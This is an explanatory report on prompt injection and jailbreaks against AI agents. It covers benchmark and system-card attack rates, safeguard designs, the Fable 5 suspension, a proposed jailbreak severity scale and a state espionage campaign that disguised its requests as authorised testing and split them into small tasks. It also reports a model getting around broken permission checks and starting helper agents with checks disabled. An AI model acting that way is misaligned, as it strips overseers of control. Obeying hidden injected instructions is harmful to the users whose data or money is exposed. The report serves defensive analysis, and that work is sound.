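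*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that focused on instructions hidden in material such as emails, documents and code. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. To win, they had to hijack the agent without the user noticing. This is possible because an assistant can, for example, forward someone's mail and still give them a good summary of their inbox. Every model failed at least once.

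### Browser and tool-using agents in 2026

Gray Swan built a benchmark from its competitions, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports that an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.4% and 4.8%. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. The Claude models ran with their ordinary misuse filters but without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

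Because these attacks are fixed, Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns to attack through search and reinforcement learning. Shade trains on the same scenarios it later attacks and gets 200 attempts at each, many more than most real attackers could manage. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. All the models reasoned before acting.

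| Test | Model | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade, 200 attempts | Fable 5.1 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |
| Operating a computer, Shade, 200 attempts | Fable 5.1 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
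| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 1.46%, 4 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 attempts | Fable 5.1 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| | Fable 5 | 6.04%, 18 of 110 | 0.09%, 1 of 110 |

In the coding and computer tests, the added safeguards were probes that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters. But with 200 attempts, the attacker still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, so the probes mostly delayed an attacker who could keep trying.

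The browser results look much better, partly because the attacks were weaker. Anthropic developed them against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them without adapting them to Fable 5.1. The safeguards were also stronger, combining the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. There were no failures in 110 scenarios, but the true failure rate on similar scenarios could still be up to about 2.7%, and these results provide little evidence about attacks designed to get past these safeguards.

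Such zeros may not persist against stronger attacks. In February, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. By September, the stronger version of Shade broke the newer Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios. The February results also varied greatly by setting. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

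When a misuse filter for cybersecurity or biology blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older Claude model answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on the older model, and none was among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The attacks that triggered the filter may have been the more dangerous ones, so Fable 5.1 may be less robust than this result suggests. Still, a filter meant to stop malicious users left honest users with a model that attackers hijacked nearly nine times out of ten.

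Developers have few comparable test results to help them choose between providers. VentureBeat's June 2026 comparison shows that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish different tests, so their figures cannot be compared directly. Outside tests can also produce much worse results than the providers' own. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight models as office agents in 147 scenarios, and every frontier model failed in most of them. Cohen and Segal's employer, Alice, works in AI safety and built the benchmark, so it has an interest in the results, as Anthropic does in its own. The two companies' tests also use different scenarios and definitions of failure, so an agent's failure rate probably depends heavily on the job it does.

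### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Since some attacks will succeed, developers also try to limit the damage they can do. The simplest way is to give the agent fewer permissions. Anthropic notes that an agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user. The part of the bookshop's assistant that summarizes reviews doesn't need customer addresses or the ability to send email, and without them a malicious review can do little more than spoil the summary.

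Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because a model can ignore an instruction in its prompt. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model got around broken permission checks or started helper agents with the checks turned off. The model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, but a hijacked agent would have the same opportunities.

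Developers can also require the user's approval before the agent does something consequential. Blockchain News describes a ChatGPT safeguard that detects when a conversation's data is about to go to a third party, and then either blocks the transfer or shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for confirmation. Showing the actual data is important because a hijacked agent could describe the action misleadingly. But people who have to approve every step soon stop reading the requests, so confirmation works best if developers save it for actions such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. A classifier can check routine actions instead, as in Anthropic's browser test, though it may miss the same attacks that the model misses.

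Developers can also keep untrusted text away from the model that holds the permissions. In the bookshop, one model with no tools could read a supplier's email and fill in a form with a title, a quantity and a price. A second model, which can place orders, would see only the form. If the software accepts only a number in the price field, an instruction in the email could not reach the second model that way. The supplier could still lie about the price. The method also suits fixed tasks better than open-ended ones such as managing an inbox, where the agent needs to understand whole messages.

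### One failure rate in four email assistants

The effect of these measures is easiest to see with the failure rate held constant. Suppose an attacker sends the same malicious email to 10,000 people whose assistants each have a 1% chance of obeying it. The expected number of exposed messages is:

exposed = N × p × q × s

N is the number of inboxes, p is the chance of a hijack, q is the chance that a hijacked assistant sends anything, and s is the number of messages it can reach. In this invented example, a month of mail is 500 messages, a single conversation is 5, and users approve one in ten malicious requests when asked to confirm them.

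| What the assistant can do | Hijacked assistants | Completed leaks | Messages exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a month of mail and send freely | 100 | 100 | 50,000 |
| Read a month of mail, but ask before sending | 100 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Read one conversation, and ask before sending | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Read mail but not send any | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A benchmark would give all four assistants the same score. Even the last one could cause harm if hijacked. It could tell its user that a supplier's bank details have changed, and the user might then pay the attacker. For a shopping assistant, s would be the money it can spend, and a $50 cap per order would likewise limit the loss from each hijacked order.

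The attacker can also try again. With ten different emails, each with an independent 1% chance of working, about 9.6% of the assistants would obey at least one, and the unrestricted design would expose nearly 480,000 messages. Limits in software don't depend on how persuasive the email is. Even if an attack worked every time, the assistant that reads one conversation and asks before sending would expose about 5,000 messages, a tenth of what the unrestricted design exposes when 1% of attacks succeed.

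## Incidents in which disguised requests reached deployed systems

The 1% failure rate in the email example is invented. A real rate would have to come from deployed systems, and outsiders usually learn of a failure there only if a developer, a researcher or a government discloses it. In June 2026, one such failure led the US government to restrict a commercial language model three days after its release, although the developer knew of no harm from the failure.

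### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes that model as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable to the public and gave the less restricted Mythos only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive use.

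US officials then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable look for vulnerabilities despite its filters. On June 12 the government issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

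*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. According to CNAS, the researchers had apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks, and the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and withdraw the model. There was a reasonable case for acting quickly, because Fable's safeguards separated the public product from a version that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and officials had evidence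 that somebody had got past them. If the bypass had proved serious, attackers could have used it while experts were still analysing it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a bypass. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if one narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall.

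### Whether anyone can build safeguards without a bypass

Anthropic suspected that no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and expected someone to eventually find a universal one for Fable. The company has an interest in saying so, but CNAS, which wants the government to be better prepared for such incidents, agrees about the technology. A model or filter learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples, and better examples make that boundary more accurate but not exact. This argument is less rigorous than the impossibility proofs, but it applies to ordinary models.

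CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. That summer, FAR.AI searched through 1,500 fixed composites and found no universal jailbreak for the same model. OpenAI may have repaired the weakness in between, but we would expect this difference if skilled testers find jailbreaks that a fixed search misses.

The institute also developed a jailbreak for single replies from Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic nevertheless said on June 12 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of requests to count as universal.

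Within days of the directive, cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift the ban, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The magazine's reporter Poireault (2026) later covered the models' return in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government approved Mythos for a group of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back on July 1.

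Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. In late June the government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, but said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

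### A repair outside the model

Anthropic's announced fix was a filter, a new classifier trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said that the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the model's answers in the remaining cases would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Amazon's researchers had already got past the old ones, so "strong" cannot have meant impossible to bypass. Officials lifted the controls even though the new system still missed some attempts at a known attack.

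The 99% figure is for one known technique, so, as with adversarial training, it is weak evidence about the next one. Repairing a known weakness is still worthwhile because published bypasses are the easiest to copy.

Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers the requests that the classifier blocks, and an older model later did the same for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so a blocked user might still get much the same help. This arrangement makes sense if the classifier is meant to withhold what only the stronger model can do. It is less suited to stopping people from finding simple vulnerabilities, but Anthropic says it does not want to stop that.

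This also helps explain why refusal training was poorly suited to fixing the bypass. As Anthropic describes it, the bypass amounted to asking for routine code repair. Like the question about car theft, such a request can come from someone protecting a system or someone attacking it, and the wording often doesn't show which.

In July, Anthropic published more detail on how its filters sort cybersecurity requests. The filters are meant to block malware, sabotage and, for now, riskier professional work such as developing exploits. They are meant to allow debugging and the repair of simple or already identified flaws. A third category is low-risk work that could help attackers or defenders, including the search for vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic would prefer to allow much of this work but blocks a large part of it as a "safety margin", so that a request has to look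 clearly safe to get through. It set a larger margin for Fable than for any earlier model.

The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, but even a small one matters. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 out of 10 million coding requests use the reported technique, and that the classifier stops 99 of them while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for every attack it stops. Users whose requests are wrongly blocked still get an answer from the older model, which makes the errors less disruptive.

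### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System has for about two decades let a company and a government rate the same flaw in the same terms. After the suspension, Anthropic began developing an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

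In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades what a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy. Anthropic's July draft grades all of these and also how easily an attacker can learn the technique. The details below come from that draft, which covers only cybersecurity.

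| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | Work at expert level, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
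| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The scores add up to one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, one critical jailbreak would be as serious as 125 (5³) low-severity ones at CJS-1. A developer that reported only its average score, or the number of jailbreaks it had fixed, could therefore hide a critical one.

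A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. For any other jailbreak, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, if the weakness cannot be fixed quickly or becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

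Under this rule, the scale measures the harm that one jailbreak adds, which is a poor guide to how dangerous all available models are together. When many developers use the rule, each can cite the others' models as existing tools. A capability that was dangerous when one model had it may then count as no added harm once several poorly protected models have it too.

### How the Fable 5 bypass would score

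On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass would score zero for capability gain, which would end the scoring at CJS-0. In the company's tests, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 were among the other models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of them. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

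The other axes show why officials could have found the same bypass alarming. It worked on several vulnerabilities, so its breadth was probably above zero, though Anthropic calls it narrow. If it needed little more than a request for code repair, an attacker would need little skill at prompting, which suggests a high score for ease of weaponization. Discoverability is harder to judge. Amazon reported the technique privately, which lowers the score, but a technique this simple may be easy for others to find. The bypass could therefore be real and easy to repeat, but still minor.

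The comparison with weaker models cannot settle whether the bypass was minor. The flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, so they do not show what the technique would have produced on harder code, where the model behind Fable can find flaws that others miss. To test this, assessors would need to run the bypass on a set of such flaws and compare the results with those from the less restricted Mythos. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, which is the right claim to test, but its public account describes only the comparison with other models.

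The exploit code also does not fit well with Anthropic's description of the results as routine defensive work. Anthropic's July categories list exploit development among the riskier activities that Fable should block. By that standard, the filters failed to block something they should have, even if the failure gave an attacker nothing new.

Anthropic drafted these rules soon after a dispute, and they favour its side. CNAS separately proposed scoring jailbreaks on four axes: how many kinds of request they work on, whether they last through long conversations and agentic tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people can obtain it. Like Anthropic's rules, the CNAS proposal treats help that is already available elsewhere as less serious, so that idea does not depend on Anthropic's interests. But the proposal has no rule that ends the assessment at zero, and it would have two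 government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, do the scoring. They would reproduce each attack, try variants of it and run them on models from across the industry. This testing could have settled the question about harder code before anyone decided whether to withdraw the model.

### Operators who hid their purpose

Deliberate misuse is harder to reconstruct than the Fable 5 bypass, which researchers found and whose output Anthropic could examine. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computer systems. The operators told the model it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless out of context.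 The disguise therefore combined two jailbreak techniques, false authority and splitting.

The group succeeded against a small number of its targets. Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring activity on its service, then closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations. The case fits the theoretical work on splitting and also shows that a disguise can be quite simple. Security firms carry out authorised attacks every day, so a false claim to be such a firm is hard to check from the conversation alone.

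Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its work. A refusal rate would not measure this, because the model had complied even though some of its help was worthless.

According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba in 2026 of trying to extract Claude's capabilities illicitly through almost 29 million exchanges. Developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The questions they send can be ordinary, so their purpose is hard to see in any one message. This remains an allegation by a competitor, and copying a model is a different kind of harm from a cyberattack. The case is also hard to count, since the same conduct could be treated as one incident or almost 29 million.

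### What incident records leave out

Public records of AI misuse have the same gaps the bookshop's owner would face if she read some of the assistant's conversations and found three in which it gave away an ending. She would not know how many customers tried and failed to get an ending, how many endings the assistant gave away in conversations she did not read, or whether those three customers could have found the endings elsewhere in a minute.

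If c is the number of known successes, d is the share of successes that anyone detects and n is the number of attempts, the success rate is:

rate = c / (d × n)

Incident reports usually supply only c. The table shows the rates that would fit 12 known cases under different invented assumptions.

| Share of successes detected | Total successes | Rate with 10,000 attempts | Rate with 1 million attempts |
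|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 0.24% | 0.0024% |
| 10% | 120 | 1.2% | 0.012% |
| 1% | 1,200 | 12% | 0.12% |

The highest of these rates is 5,000 times the lowest, and the 12 cases are equally consistent with all of them. Disguised requests make the rate even harder to estimate, because a disguise that fools the model may also fool the monitor. If so, the successful requests that get recorded are the ones with clumsier disguises.

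The reporting process also limits which incidents become known. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that, among frontier developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In FAR.AI's experience, developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and do not promise to act.

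People can disagree about whether a jailbreak has occurred. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers another claim from the week of Fable's release, in which a hacker said he had broken the model with a prompt. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Whether an incident database included this case would depend on whether it counted all claims or only confirmed jailbreaks, and on who confirmed them.

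Developers are starting to collect more information about attacks. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, and it requires 30-day retention of customers' data for the model so that it can investigate attacks. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement among all members of the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This should help companies recognize an attacker who moves from one service to another, but it does not by itself give outsiders a count of attempts.

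To estimate a rate, a developer would first have to define an attempt, for example as one person's effort to obtain one kind of harmful help, however many messages it takes. It would then need to audit both flagged and unflagged conversations. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a month and its monitor flags 100,000. Staff read a random 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 50 in which the user obtained harmful help, which suggests about 5,000 among the 100,000. They also read a random 10,000 of the unflagged conversations and find none. At 95% confidence, the rate among unflagged conversations could still be as high as 0.03%, or about 30,000 successes that the monitor missed. To lower this limit to 1,000, staff would have to read about 300,000 unflagged conversations and find none.

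A cheaper method is for staff to send disguised requests from ordinary-looking accounts and count how many the monitor catches. If it caught 40 of 200, the detected share would be about 20%, so 12 known cases would suggest about 60 in total. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the testers' disguises match real ones, and the most skilled attackers probably use disguises that the testers have not thought of.

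Knowing how much the model's help added requires a comparison with what the attacker would otherwise have done:

added risk = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best alternative)

A state espionage group has skilled staff and other tools. If it would have broken into 50% of its targets without Claude and broke into 55% with it, the model was involved in every success but raised the number of successes by only a tenth. The model may also have let the group attack more targets with the same staff, which a comparison of success rates doesn't measure. Controlled trials could measure both effects by giving similar teams the same practice targets, with and without the model, and recording their successes and hours.

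A severity score does not fill these gaps, because it rates how bad a jailbreak could be, not how often people use it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS, which scores the severity of software flaws, and in EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit them. An EPSS for jailbreaks would need records of attempts and outcomes from many services, most of which only the developers hold.
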